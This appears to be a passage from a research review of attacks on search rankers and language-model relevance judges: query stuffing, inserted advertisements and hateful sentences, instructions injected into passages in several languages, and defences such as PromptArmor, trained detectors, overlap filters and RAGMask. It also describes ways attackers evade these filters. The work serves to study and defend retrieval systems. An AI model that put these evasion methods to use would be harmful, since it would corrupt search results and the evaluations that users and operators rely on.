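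All eight models learned to favour the position where answers tended to appear in their training examples. When the answer was in the first 100 characters, a version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on early answers scored 67.2, and one trained on late answers scored 41.5. When the answer came after the first 500 characters, the early-trained version scored 40.7 and the late-trained version scored 70.2. Balanced training reduced the PSI on short passages by 57% to 87% compared with the worst skewed version.

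This is the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the preference changed with it. The cause also fits the results for Tamber's rerankers MonoT5 and MiniLM, which were fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and it may help explain why E5-unsup, which had no such fine-tuning, behaved differently. However, the synthetic training queries differ from the data used to train commercial models, and some tendencies that existed before fine-tuning persisted.

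The preference for early text can also begin before a model is trained on search data. *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) found that a model's document vectors were already closest to the opening text after contrastive pre-training, a stage in which the model learns to match related pieces of text. Those pieces came equally often from all parts of the documents, so the preference can't have come from early answers in that stage's examples.

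Developers may have little reason to remove the preference for early text. On FEVER, a BEIR dataset where most of the evidence comes early, Yu and colleagues' models scored 49.1 on average after training on early answers and 35.7 after balanced training. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training did better.

#### Pooling and attention

Pooling turns the representations of all the tokens into one vector. Some encoders use the representation of a single special token, so text that this token attends to more has more influence. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined Wikipedia articles into long documents in every possible order and found that the document's vector usually represented the first article best. In one of the two models they tested, the special token also attended most to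 the first block of text, but the attention pattern only partly matched the representation pattern. The other model, which averages all tokens instead, showed the same bias toward the first article.

Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, then changed the attention without retraining the model. They divided the text into blocks, worked out weights that would give each block equal attention, and mixed these with the original weights:

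$$\hat{a}_k=\lambda\,a_k^{\text{cal}}+(1-\lambda)\,a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the original attention to token $k$, $a_k^{\text{cal}}$ is the evened-out attention, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change from 0 to 1. With the change at full strength in half of its layers, GTE-multilingual-base improved from 72.2 to 77.7 for answers at the end and fell from 87.2 to 82.7 for answers at the beginning. Attention therefore accounts for at least part of the effect. When Yu and colleagues trained one model with four different pooling methods, its position preference followed the training data each time. The two findings are compatible, because training may be what teaches a model to attend to early text.

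Spreading attention more evenly should reduce the influence of a query added at the start of a passage about goldfish, but it should also increase the influence of an advertisement added at the end of a good passage. Michail and colleagues measured ordinary retrieval and did not test either kind of injection.

#### Position encoding

The usual ways of representing word order in transformers differ in how they treat distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE), for example, tends to favour nearby tokens, so a model that uses it and takes its vector from the last token should favour the end of a document. Qwen3-Embedding is built this way but favours the beginning. Lee and colleagues suspected that encoding played a part, but they found a preference for the beginning whichever method a model used. Yu and colleagues could also steer the position preference of a model with no explicit position encoding.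 The choice of encoding may change the strength of the effect, but it doesn't appear to determine its direction.

#### Truncation and chunking

Many encoders accept only a limited number of tokens, and systems often cut off the rest, which then has no effect on the vector. A model trained on shortened documents also learns mostly from their beginnings. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists truncation among the previously proposed causes of position bias, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zeng and colleagues link NV-Embed-v2's poor results on long documents to its short training texts, yet that model favoured the end. Truncation also can't affect a 58-word MS MARCO passage at search time, so it could explain Tamber's results only through training.

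Chunking means splitting a long document into shorter pieces before encoding them. Michail and colleagues encoded the pieces separately and averaged their vectors. With GTE-multilingual-base, this nearly removed the difference between positions, but the score for answers at the beginning fell from 87.2 to 76.9. Many systems instead index each piece as a separate passage, so the position of added text within its piece matters more than its position on the page. An advertisement at the foot of a long page might become the first sentence of a piece, where Tamber's results suggest it would lower the piece's rank the most.

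## Tests of language models as relevance judges

As a relevance judge, GPT-4o almost never accepts a passage like the goldfish one, even with the query at the top. It accepts passages like the one with the vodka sentence far more often, and gave its highest grade to 53.2% of relevant passages that opened with an off-topic sentence. Adding query words misleads some other judges much more easily. The newest judges in these tests date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

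### Query words in passages without an answer

Alaofi and colleagues tested nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, using queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2021 and 2022. They added query words to two kinds of passage. For each of the 53 queries from 2021, they made a nonsense passage of 100 random words. They also drew 50 real passages for each combination of model and prompt. A search system had returned these passages for the query, but both the human assessors and the judge being tested had rejected them.

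Each model graded pages with three prompts. The basic prompt gives the four-point scale and asks only for a number. The rationale prompt asks for an explanation before the grade. The utility prompt asks the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and to consider how trustworthy the page is and how well it matches the searcher's intent.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a score of 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages (about 14 of 53) when they contained the full query. It made this mistake less often when the query's words were scattered separately, or with either of the other prompts. GPT-4 also made more mistakes as the nonsense passages grew longer, even though a longer passage should dilute a single copy of the query. Length had no consistent effect on the other models.

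All nine models made larger errors on the rejected passages than on the nonsense. GPT-4 graded more of the rejected passages above 0 than it did the nonsense, but mostly gave them only a 1. The mean absolute error counts every 1 as a mistake, which is rather strict. A 1 means only that the passage is related to the query, and a passage that a search engine returned for that query may well be, so these grades are much easier to justify than the top grades for random words.

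GPT-4o was highly resistant, especially on the nonsense passages. Even so, the unaltered passages it wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words on average (81%) than those it correctly rejected (71%). The words may not have caused these mistakes, because passages that nearly answer a query also tend to share its vocabulary. The injection tests are better evidence that query words cause mistakes, since only the added words changed.

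### Why GPT-4o resisted query injection in Tamber's tests

Tamber tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on the random and scrambled passages that had fooled many of the rankers. GPT-4o gave none of them a relevance grade of 2 or 3 when the query was placed at the start, even with three copies. Across all the query and keyword tests on TREC queries, its highest rate of such grades was 1.0%, for keywords repeated three times in random passages.

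Llama's rates were below 6% except when Tamber put the keywords at the end of scrambled passages, where Llama gave 22.3% of them at least a 2. When Tamber put the full query there instead, the rate was 4.7%. Tamber has no explanation for the difference.

Most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the finding that query words easily fool judges comes from comparing different models. Both studies found GPT-4o resistant to query words in nonsense passages, and the 26% figure is for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt cannot explain GPT-4o's better result, because Tamber used the same basic prompt that had made GPT-4 most vulnerable.

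Tamber's random passages usually had nothing to do with the query, while the rejected passages that Alaofi and colleagues used had all come up in a search for it. A rise from 0 to 1 counts toward the mean absolute error but not toward Tamber's success rates.

GPT-4o was also less resistant when the passage was already close to an answer. Tamber added one copy of the query to the start of passages that GPT-4o had graded 2. The grade rose to 3 in 46.0% of cases and fell in about 6%. If the changes had come only from random variation in GPT-4o's grading, more grades should have fallen, so the query itself probably pushed the grades up.

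Some of these rises may be justified. If a passage lists symptoms without naming the condition, adding "symptoms of high blood pressure" at the start clarifies what the list is about. But the query adds no facts, and it is unlikely that nearly half of the passages needed only a heading to become perfect answers.

GPT-4o's near-immunity has been shown only for everyday web queries. To save money, Tamber used only Llama on the BEIR collections. When a random passage opened with the query, Llama gave a grade of 2 or higher to 25.3% of the passages for SciFact and 15.9% for Climate-FEVER, but to fewer than 4% for FiQA, NFCorpus and TREC-COVID. On scrambled passages, the rates were 40.2% for SciFact and 34.7% for Climate-FEVER.

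Only SciFact and Climate-FEVER use claims as queries, and a passage can appear to assert a claim that has been copied into it. This explanation fits the judge, Llama, better than the reranker MonoT5-large, because the questions in FiQA rarely fooled Llama but had fooled MonoT5-large.

### The question and its answer

Four smaller judges gave very different results in the same kind of test. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both the human assessors and the model had rejected. The sentence was the query itself, a neutral statement that mentioned the query's content words, or an answer that used none of those words.

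One of their queries was "do goldfish grow". In the answer, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote and the researchers checked, "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives under suitable conditions. The neutral statement described the terms "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping.

Gemma 3 gave most of the passages a 3 when they opened with the query. When they opened with an answer, most of the models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Gemma therefore graded passages higher for containing the query than for answering it. A 2 would have been reasonable for the passages with an answer, since the rest of the text was irrelevant, but a 1 was too low. Some of the low grades may be due to strained wording, such as "orange cyprinid" for a goldfish.

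The query misled Mistral and Qwen 3 much less often, and Qwen usually gave a 0 to passages with the neutral statement. Qwen was the largest of the four models and Gemma one of the two smallest. However, the models also differ in training, so four are too few to show that size caused the difference.

A judge's confidence would not help to find its mistakes. Yu, Li and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to its chosen grade for unaltered passages from TREC 2019. Gemma averaged 0.989 for passages it wrongly accepted and 0.987 for those it correctly accepted. The other three models were only slightly less confident in their wrong acceptances than in their correct ones.

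### Off-topic sentences and the grading scale

To test off-topic injection, Tamber added random MS MARCO sentences to passages that the judge had scored highest for the query. The published success rates combine grades 2 and 3. The table separates them by subtraction because the two grades mean very different things for an altered passage.

| Judge | Added text | Graded 3 | Graded 2 | Graded 0 or 1 |
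|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | one sentence at the start | 53.2% | 44.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | one sentence in the middle | 31.7% | 62.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | one sentence at the end | 30.6% | 65.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | two sentences at the start | 55.7% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | one sentence at the start | 22.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | one sentence in the middle | 25.1% | 45.7% | 29.2% |
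| Llama 3.1 | one sentence at the end | 17.6% | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | two sentences at the start | 13.2% | 48.4% | 38.4% |

A list of symptoms with a vodka advertisement in it fits the scale's description of a 2, an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". GPT-4o therefore followed its instructions when it gave such passages a 2, and the 97.9% that received at least a 2 should not count as a failure rate. A 3 requires the passage to be dedicated to the query, and a passage with an unrelated sentence added is not. The relevant failure rate for one sentence added at the start is the 53.2% that received a 3.

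On this scale, the most suitable grade is a 2, and GPT-4o gave it more often than Llama in three of the four tests. GPT-4o also gave more 3s, and Tamber concludes that GPT-4o, the stronger model, is more vulnerable to off-topic sentences than Llama. But Llama gave 40.5% of the passages a 0 or a 1. Both grades mean that the passage doesn't answer the query, yet the added text didn't remove any answer that the original passage contained.

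These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the same passages' grades before the change. The judge's highest-scoring passage for a query may have received only a 2 originally, in which case a 2 afterwards does not show that the judge detected the advertisement.

#### Position and number of sentences

Rankers tend to penalise off-topic text most at the start of a passage, but GPT-4o penalised it least there. It gave a grade of 3 to 53.2% of passages with the off-topic sentence at the start and 30.6% with it at the end. Tamber found this hard to explain. There are two possible explanations, both untested. An answer at the end of the passage is the last thing the model processes before it produces a grade, which may explain the difference. The model may also have learned to overlook an off-topic first line because web passages often begin with a stray line from elsewhere on the page.

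Adding a second unrelated sentence at the start raised GPT-4o's share of 3s from 53.2% to 55.7%, which Tamber also calls counterintuitive. The difference is only about 12 of 485 passages and could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the second sentence did not make GPT-4o any stricter. Llama's share of 3s fell from 22.6% to 13.2%, as one would expect.

#### Generated passages

GPT-4o was even more lenient when it had written the original passage. When the answers it had generated for Tamber had a random sentence added at the start, it gave a 3 to 93.0% of those about 50 words long, 98.6% of the 100-word answers and all of the 200-word answers. Llama gave nearly all of the 100-word passages a 2 and only 0.4% a 3.

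GPT-4o may recognise and prefer its own style, but the test does not show this. The passages were written to be perfect answers by GPT-4o's standards, so they could probably lose more relevance than ordinary web text before their scores dropped. In the longest passages, the added sentence was also a small part of the text. Even so, a passage that opens with an unrelated sentence is not strictly "dedicated to the query", and a judge that always gives a 3 offers no protection against this attack.

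#### Hateful sentences

GPT-4o gave a 3, the score for a perfect passage, to 53.2% of passages that started with a random sentence and 41.4% of those that started with a hateful sentence from ToxiGen. Microsoft's content filter blocked some of the requests with hateful sentences, and Tamber recorded each blocked request as a 0. But only 4.0% of the passages with hateful sentences scored below 2, so the filter can explain at most about a third of the drop. GPT-4o seems to have been slightly less likely to rate a passage perfect when the added text was hateful. Llama gave a 3 to more of the passages with hateful sentences (26.7%) than of those with random sentences (22.6%).

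The scale measures only relevance, not harm. Under these instructions, a passage that lists the symptoms correctly and also insults an ethnic group should still get a 2. Search engine operators would want to remove that passage, so they need different instructions or a separate check.

### A defensive prompt

Tamber added two rules to GPT-4o's basic prompt. The judge had to give a 0 to any passage with harmful or malicious content irrelevant to the query, and could not give a 3 to a passage with completely random or unrelated content. The table shows averages over the positions and numbers of added sentences. The last column is the mean absolute error against human grades for ordinary passages.

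| Queries | Prompt | Random sentences: graded 3 / at least 2 | Hateful sentences: graded 3 / at least 2 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | basic | 42.5% / 96.6% | 24.0% / 76.9% | 0.563 |
| TREC 2019 | defensive | 9.8% / 89.5% | 0.9% / 16.9% | 0.637 |
| TREC 2020 | basic | 42.2% / 95.0% | 23.7% / 78.4% | 0.461 |
| TREC 2020 | defensive | 11.1% / 90.5% | 1.2% / 17.3% | 0.564 |

The rules achieved their stated aims fairly well. The share of passages with random sentences that received a 3 fell by about three quarters. Although 89.5% still received at least a 2, most of these scores complied with the new rule, which prohibited only a 3, and the original scale allows a 2. Tamber nonetheless argues that the success rates remained high. The clear failures are the 9.8% of passages with random sentences that received a 3 despite the rule, and the 16.9% of passages with hateful sentences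 that received at least a 2 when they should have received a 0.

This limits how an operator can use the grade. A search system that keeps every passage graded 2 or 3 would still let through about nine in ten passages with a random advertisement. If it kept only those graded 3, it would also lose every untampered passage whose answer is a little unclear. One number cannot show both how well a passage answers the query and whether someone has tampered with it, so asking the judge about tampering separately would make more sense, though Tamber did not test this.

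The prompt also reduced agreement with human assessors, raising the mean error by 13% on the 2019 queries and by 22% on the 2020 queries. Some increase was likely because the assessors had graded the passages without these rules. The judge may also have begun to mark down legitimate web passages that contain an unrelated line. Tamber did not examine which passages caused the change, which search engine operators would need to know before using the prompt.

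### Newer models and other languages

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, tested two open models from 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B. They took passages from TREC 2022 and added either the query or an instruction to the judge, in English and seven other languages, including Arabic, Irish, Swahili and Vietnamese. They also tested PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model removes injected text before the passage reaches the judge.

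The table shows the false-positive rate, which is how often the judge rated a passage higher than the human assessors did. Without injection, it was 22% for GPT-OSS and 26% for Qwen. Vo and colleagues give baselines of 19% and 23% elsewhere in the paper, so differences of two or three points mean little.

| Judge | Added text | English, no filter | Other languages, no filter | English, filtered | Other languages, filtered |
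|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | query | 27% | 25–31% | 21% | 19–20% |
| GPT-OSS | instruction | 69% | 18–38% | 25% | 19–20% |
| GPT-OSS | reworded query | – | – | 23% | 19–20% |
| GPT-OSS | distracting text | – | – | 24% | 18–22% |
| Qwen | query | 38% | 30–36% | 29% | 28–30% |
| Qwen | instruction | 54% | 31–62% | 30% | 28–29% |
| Qwen | reworded query | – | – | 32% | 27–28% |
| Qwen | distracting text | – | – | 35% | 28–33% |

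Adding the query in English raised the false-positive rate by 5 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 12 for Qwen. These effects are moderate, but they occurred on passages that search systems had retrieved for the query, and Alaofi and colleagues had also found judges weaker on such passages. The attack still worked when the query was translated, and for GPT-OSS the Vietnamese version was slightly more effective than the English one. A filter that matches the query's exact words would miss the translations.

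The choice of language had a statistically significant effect, but the analysis covered about 175,000 labels, enough to make very small effects significant. Language, model and the interaction between them together accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the judges' errors.

Without a filter, injected instructions were more dangerous than added queries, but PromptArmor found them easily. It usually did not recognise an added query as an attack, since a page may mention its subject for honest reasons. Vo and colleagues then changed PromptArmor to look for queries, and this version removed nearly all direct copies. They don't say which version produced the filtered results in the table, though the low rates for copied queries suggest it was the changed one.

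An attacker can try to get past the filter by rewording the query or by adding irrelevant text that reads like part of the passage. Vo and colleagues conclude that both methods work. The evidence is strongest for Qwen with irrelevant text, where the rate reached 35% in English. For GPT-OSS, the filtered rates for reworded queries in other languages were no higher than the baseline. The table also has no unfiltered rates for these two attacks, so it does not show how much of their effect the filter removed.

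PromptArmor sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text in passages that had nothing to remove, which can cause new grading mistakes.

### Comparison with human assessors

These studies have human grades only for the original passages, so it is unknown how often a trained assessor would accept a passage with the query pasted into it, or give a 3 to one with an advertisement. Matching words probably influence people too, since Alaofi and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect in human assessors. But it is hard to imagine a trained assessor calling a string of random words a perfect answer, as GPT-4 did in about a quarter of cases.

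The comparison is more direct on unaltered passages. The table covers the larger models with the basic prompt. Grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, and the human assessors judged 33% of these passages relevant.

| Judge | Passages it called relevant | Of these, relevant to the assessors | Of those it rejected, not relevant to the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 84% | 39% | 98% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 49% | 94% |
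| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 49% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 84% |

Most of the judges labeled far more passages relevant than the assessors did, so their rejections were reliable but their acceptances often were not. The prompt also affected the grades. GPT-4 called 53% of passages relevant, but only 31% when it had to explain its grade first.

GPT-4o was about as strict as the assessors overall, and its agreement with them was comparable to the highest agreement between people in earlier studies of other collections. But they did not always accept the same passages. According to the figures in the table, GPT-4o rejected about a third of the passages that the assessors called relevant and accepted only about 15% of the non-relevant ones. GPT-4 rejected about a ninth of the relevant passages and accepted about 35% of the non-relevant ones.

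If a search engine used GPT-4o to recheck its results and dropped every passage graded below 2, it would remove almost every random passage with a query pasted in, but also many good passages. Dropping only passages graded 0 would keep more of the good ones, but an attacker's passage would then need only a grade of 1 to stay in the results. Assessors disagree with one another, so some of the rejections of good passages may be reasonable.

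A judge's agreement with people on ordinary passages only partly predicts how well it will handle an attack. Alaofi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between agreement and average error in the stuffing tests across 27 combinations of model and prompt. Judges that agreed better with people usually made smaller errors, but agreement accounts for less than half of the variation in error. Judges given the basic prompt, for example, agreed well with people but did badly on the stuffed passages.

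A bias towards query words could also affect which search systems appear to be best. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a longer study with the same nine models, found signs that judges boost traditional systems more than neural ones. Over-rewarding matching words could explain this, since BM25, a traditional system, selects passages by those words. However, the capable judges and the human assessors never reached opposite, statistically significant conclusions about which of two systems was better.

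The risk is greater when the same model both ranks the results and evaluates them. Alaofi and colleagues describe how Clarke and Dietz earlier used the official judge's model to produce their entry for a TREC track. The entry ranked fifth by the model's judgments and 28th by human judgments. Likewise, a search engine that relied on one language model to reject doctored passages could not use that model to count the ones it missed.

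## Tests of filters and retrained rankers

A search engine can filter out altered passages before ranking them, or retrain its ranker to score them lower. Both kinds of defence work well against injected text that resembles the examples used to build them, but much less well against unfamiliar text. Most also remove or demote some honest passages. Most need only a small model or a simple formula, so they cost far less to run than a language model judge with a defensive prompt.

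### Classifiers trained on injected text

Tamber trained two detectors from ModernBERT-base, a small BERT-type language model. Each detector classifies a passage, without needing a query, by whether someone has added text to it, so an operator can check a whole collection once, before anyone searches it. The training examples came from MS MARCO. Some were random or scrambled passages with one to three copies of a query or its keywords added, and others were relevant passages with one or two unrelated sentences added. The clean examples were unaltered passages and queries.

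The two detectors differed only in the unrelated sentences in their training data, which were varied sentences from MS MARCO for one and hateful sentences from ToxiGen for the other. Each cell of the table gives the MS MARCO detector's figure first, then the ToxiGen detector's.

| Collection | Clean passages flagged | Copied queries missed | Random sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
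| MS MARCO (TREC 2019) | 1.2% / 0.7% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.8% / 26.3% | 0.9% / 0.5% |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.3% / 0.4% | 0.5% / 10.2% | 0.7% / 18.2% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
| FiQA | 3.2% / 12.6% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 0.8% / 12.9% | 0.9% / 0.4% |
| NFCorpus | 1.3% / 1.1% | 2.2% / 4.6% | 1.0% / 13.7% | 0.9% / 0.9% |
| SciFact | 1.0% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 11.6% | 0.8% / 12.2% | 0.7% / 0.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 1.4% / 1.2% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 8.9% / 23.7% | 12.7% / 5.3% |

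The detector trained on varied sentences missed at most 2.2% of the copied queries. The one trained on hateful sentences missed up to 11.6%, although both had the same kind of query injection in their training data. It did worst on SciFact and Climate-FEVER, where the queries are claims, and a claim pasted into an unrelated passage looks much like any other off-topic sentence. A detector trained on varied sentences may learn to notice a change of subject, while one trained on hateful sentences may rely on abusive language. Tamber did not test this explanation.

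Training the detector on hateful sentences also made it flag 12.6% of the clean passages in FiQA, or about 7,300 forum posts, apparently because the posters write informally and sometimes swear.

Even a rate of 1.2% means about 103,000 flagged passages in a collection as large as MS MARCO. If an attacker had planted 1,000 passages and the detector found every one, about 99% of the flagged passages would still come from the original collection. Some of these original passages do combine unrelated sentences, because programs that extract text from complex web pages can join pieces that don't belong together. The detector can't distinguish these accidents from an attacker's insertions, so lowering a flagged passage's score would be safer than deleting it.

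The test injections were made the same way as the training ones, by copying the query word for word or inserting a ready-made sentence. A harder test would reword the query or use a language model to write a sentence that fits the passage.

### Unfamiliar attacks

In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on attacks the detectors were not trained on. They built about 164,000 altered MS MARCO passages with three of the attacks described earlier: PRADA's synonyms, PAT's short optimised phrases, and their own method of adding a connecting sentence. They kept only alterations that made MiniLM rank the passage higher. None of the three attacks simply copies the query, so the results show how well detectors generalise rather than how well they find plain query injection.

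One detector was a TF-IDF-based term spam score from the era of keyword stuffing. With its threshold set on PRADA's passages, it flagged 0.8% of them, 1.6% of PAT's and 3.9% of the passages with connecting sentences. It also flagged under 1% of the original passages, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it flagged so few passages of any kind.

Perplexity, the fluency measure, worked better on clumsy alterations than on fluent ones. With its threshold also set on PRADA's passages, it flagged 69.8% of them but 17.2% of the passages with connecting sentences. It also flagged 16.4% of the corresponding originals, so it was barely better than chance at detecting fluent additions.

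Classifiers built on BERT and the related model RoBERTa did very well when their training covered all three attacks, but poorly on attacks missing from their training. An operator can retrain a classifier whenever a new attack appears, but only after someone has found and labelled examples of it.

Giving the classifier both the query and the passage improved its accuracy on balanced sets of altered and original passages, but made it discard relevant passages in a more realistic test. The original passages had ranked between 51st and 1,000th, so most of them probably matched their queries poorly, and the attacks had made them match better. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a close match as a sign of tampering. In the realistic test, at most three of the 1,000 candidates for a query were altered, so discarding relevant passages could do more harm than the attack.

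### Scoring short windows for promotion

To detect advertisements, Parry and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 15,000 spans of text from a collection of propaganda in news articles, reasoning that promotion uses similar language. They did not train it on any of the advertisements in their experiment. They then compared scoring the whole passage at once with moving a short window along the passage and scoring each part separately.

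The table gives results for advertisements placed just after the most relevant sentence. Half of the test passages contained an advertisement, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Advertisement | Accuracy, whole passage | Accuracy, windows | Share found, whole passage | Share found, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected Wikipedia sentence | 54.8% | 93.9% | 13.7% | 95.9% |
| Written by Llama 2 | 57.7% | 68.3% | 19.5% | 44.6% |
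| Written by GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 70.6% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

An advertisement is one of several sentences in a passage, but it can fill most of a window. Parry and colleagues chose windows to limit attention bleed-through from the relevant text. A simpler possible reason for the improvement is that the classifier had learned from short spans, which are closer in length to windows than to passages. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

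The 93.9% accuracy was measured on only five fixed sentences, repeated across many passages. When the advertisements were written to suit the passage, the windows detected fewer than half, because the generated sentences were more about the passage's own subject and perhaps contained less obvious praise. An attacker could also try generating neutral statements about the product instead of promotional ones. The detector is also unlikely to flag the goldfish passage, because the added query promotes nothing.

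Over 92% of the passages flagged in the test with Wikipedia sentences contained an advertisement, so Parry and colleagues expect false alarms to do little harm. But that figure depends on half of all passages in the test having an advertisement. The published rates imply that the window method flagged about 8% of the clean passages. If only one passage in a hundred had an advertisement, about nine in ten flagged passages would be clean.

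#### Mixing the score into the ranking

Instead of deleting flagged passages, Parry and colleagues combined the ranker's score with a score for being free of promotion:

$$S(q,d)=\alpha\,S_{\text{rank}}(q,d)+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{clean}}(d)$$

Here $S_{\text{clean}}$ is one minus the probability that a window contains promotion, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives it more influence. The printed formula uses the window with the lowest probability, so a passage with one clean window would score well whatever the other windows contained. Using the window with the highest probability would make more sense.

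In this test, every query had 100 original passages and an altered copy of each. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5's advertisements at the end of the passages. The last column averages the reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) of the first relevant passage with an advertisement, so lower is better.

| Ranker | Best $\alpha$ | nDCG@10 before / after | Reciprocal rank of promotion before / after |
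|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.1 | 0.346 / 0.404 | 0.257 / 0.139 |
| ColBERT | 0.1 | 0.510 / 0.607 | 0.334 / 0.126 |
| MonoT5 | 0.6 | 0.506 / 0.606 | 0.406 / 0.134 |
| Contriever | 0.4 | 0.471 / 0.567 | 0.381 / 0.139 |

The gains are large even though the classifier found only about half of these advertisements, probably because each altered passage competed with its own clean copy. The two have nearly the same relevance score, so the clean copy can rank first if the classifier rates the altered passage as only slightly more likely to be promotional, even when that rating is too low to flag the passage. On the live web, a page with an advertisement usually has no clean copy to replace it.

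The values of $\alpha$ are also the ones that gave the best nDCG@10, apparently on the test queries themselves, so the results look better than an operator should expect. When the advertisement was in the middle of the passage, the method also lowered the reciprocal rank of MonoT5's first relevant result by about 0.07 for two of the three kinds of advertisement, a statistically significant drop.

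### Rejecting documents that match too well

An overlap filter needs no training. Sung and colleagues calculated how much of the query each document contains, giving rare words more weight:

$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{IDF}(t)}{\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)}$$

The filter moves down a list of 50 candidates, rejecting any document whose coverage $C$ reaches a chosen threshold, until ten have passed. A document that contains a copy of the query has a coverage of 1, regardless of its other text. With a threshold of 0.95, the filter therefore removed every full-query injection from the top ten on both SciFact and NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues point out that the filter succeeded because its rule was matched to the attack, so the result does not show that it is a good general detector.

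The same rule removes legitimate documents that happen to contain all the query's words, which is rare for a long scientific claim but common for a two-word query. With no attacker present, the filter lowered nDCG@10 from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact, but halved it from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus, where queries are much shorter. Many of the rejected documents would have been good results, since BM25 scores documents higher for containing the query's words.

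An attacker can avoid the filter by leaving out part of the query. If a query has five equally rare words, a document with four of them has a coverage of 0.8 and passes the 0.95 threshold. When Sung and colleagues tested documents with four query words at that threshold, a planted document still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduced these rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but nDCG@10 on the clean collections fell to 0.082 and 0.065, which would make the search engine nearly useless.

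#### Diversity reranking

Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method for avoiding repetitive results. It picks the highest-scoring document first, then repeatedly adds the document $d$ with the highest value of:

$$\lambda\,\text{rel}(q,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in R}\text{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $R$ is the set of documents already chosen, and $\lambda$ was 0.7. Five documents planted for the same query resemble one another, so once MMR has chosen one, it lowers the scores of the rest. This made room for some genuine documents and raised nDCG@10 under attack from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, but only from 0.160 to 0.164 on NFCorpus.

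Under MMR, target exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. MMR doesn't penalize the first document it picks, and one planted document in the top ten counts as exposure. It would be even less effective against an attacker who plants only one document, or five that differ from one another.

### Splitting and masking passages

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) proposed two defences that protect dual encoders without retraining them. They tested both against an attack that closely matches the goldfish case. For each of 512 queries, they added text to three random documents to make the system retrieve them, and in one version the added text was the query itself. They ran the tests with four dual encoders on FiQA and Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million documents.

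RAGPart splits a document into fragments and encodes each one separately. It then averages the vectors of different groups of fragments, runs a search with each set of averages, and keeps the documents that appear in the most result lists. A query pasted into the goldfish passage would affect one fragment, and the other fragments would pull the average back towards fish-keeping. This requires a larger index. With five fragments in groups of three, every document needs ten vectors instead of one.

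RAGMask hides one segment of a few words at a time in each retrieved document and measures how much the document's similarity to the query falls. If the drop reaches a set threshold, RAGMask removes the segment and ranks the document again. In the earlier toy example, hiding the query in the goldfish passage would lower the similarity from 0.6 to 0. Hiding any one segment of a passage that discusses symptoms throughout would lower it much less.

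Both methods reduced attack success across the two collections and four encoders, and Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the methods preserved performance on clean searches. Perplexity filters failed to separate documents with copied queries from clean ones. Copied queries do raise perplexity, as the earlier finding showed, but the higher average can still lie within the normal range for clean documents.

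RAGMask could penalize an honest document whose only answer is in one sentence, since hiding that sentence would also cause a sharp fall in similarity. An attacker could exploit RAGMask's reliance on single segments by repeating the query in several places, because hiding one copy would leave the others. Copies in every fragment would also weaken RAGPart's averaging. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested spreading out words chosen with the model's gradients, but repeating the plain query would be a simpler test.

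RAGMask does not protect against off-topic text. It removes a segment only if masking that segment lowers the similarity, and masking a vodka advertisement in a list of symptoms would normally raise it.

### Retraining the retriever

The first version of Tamber's paper also fine-tuned BGE-base to move altered passages away from the query. Dual encoders commonly learn from a contrastive loss, which is small when a query is much closer to its relevant passage than to the other passages in the batch. Tamber added altered passages to that comparison:

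$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q_i,p_j)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(q_i,x_j)/\tau'}+\sum_j e^{s(q_i,y_j)/\tau'}}$$

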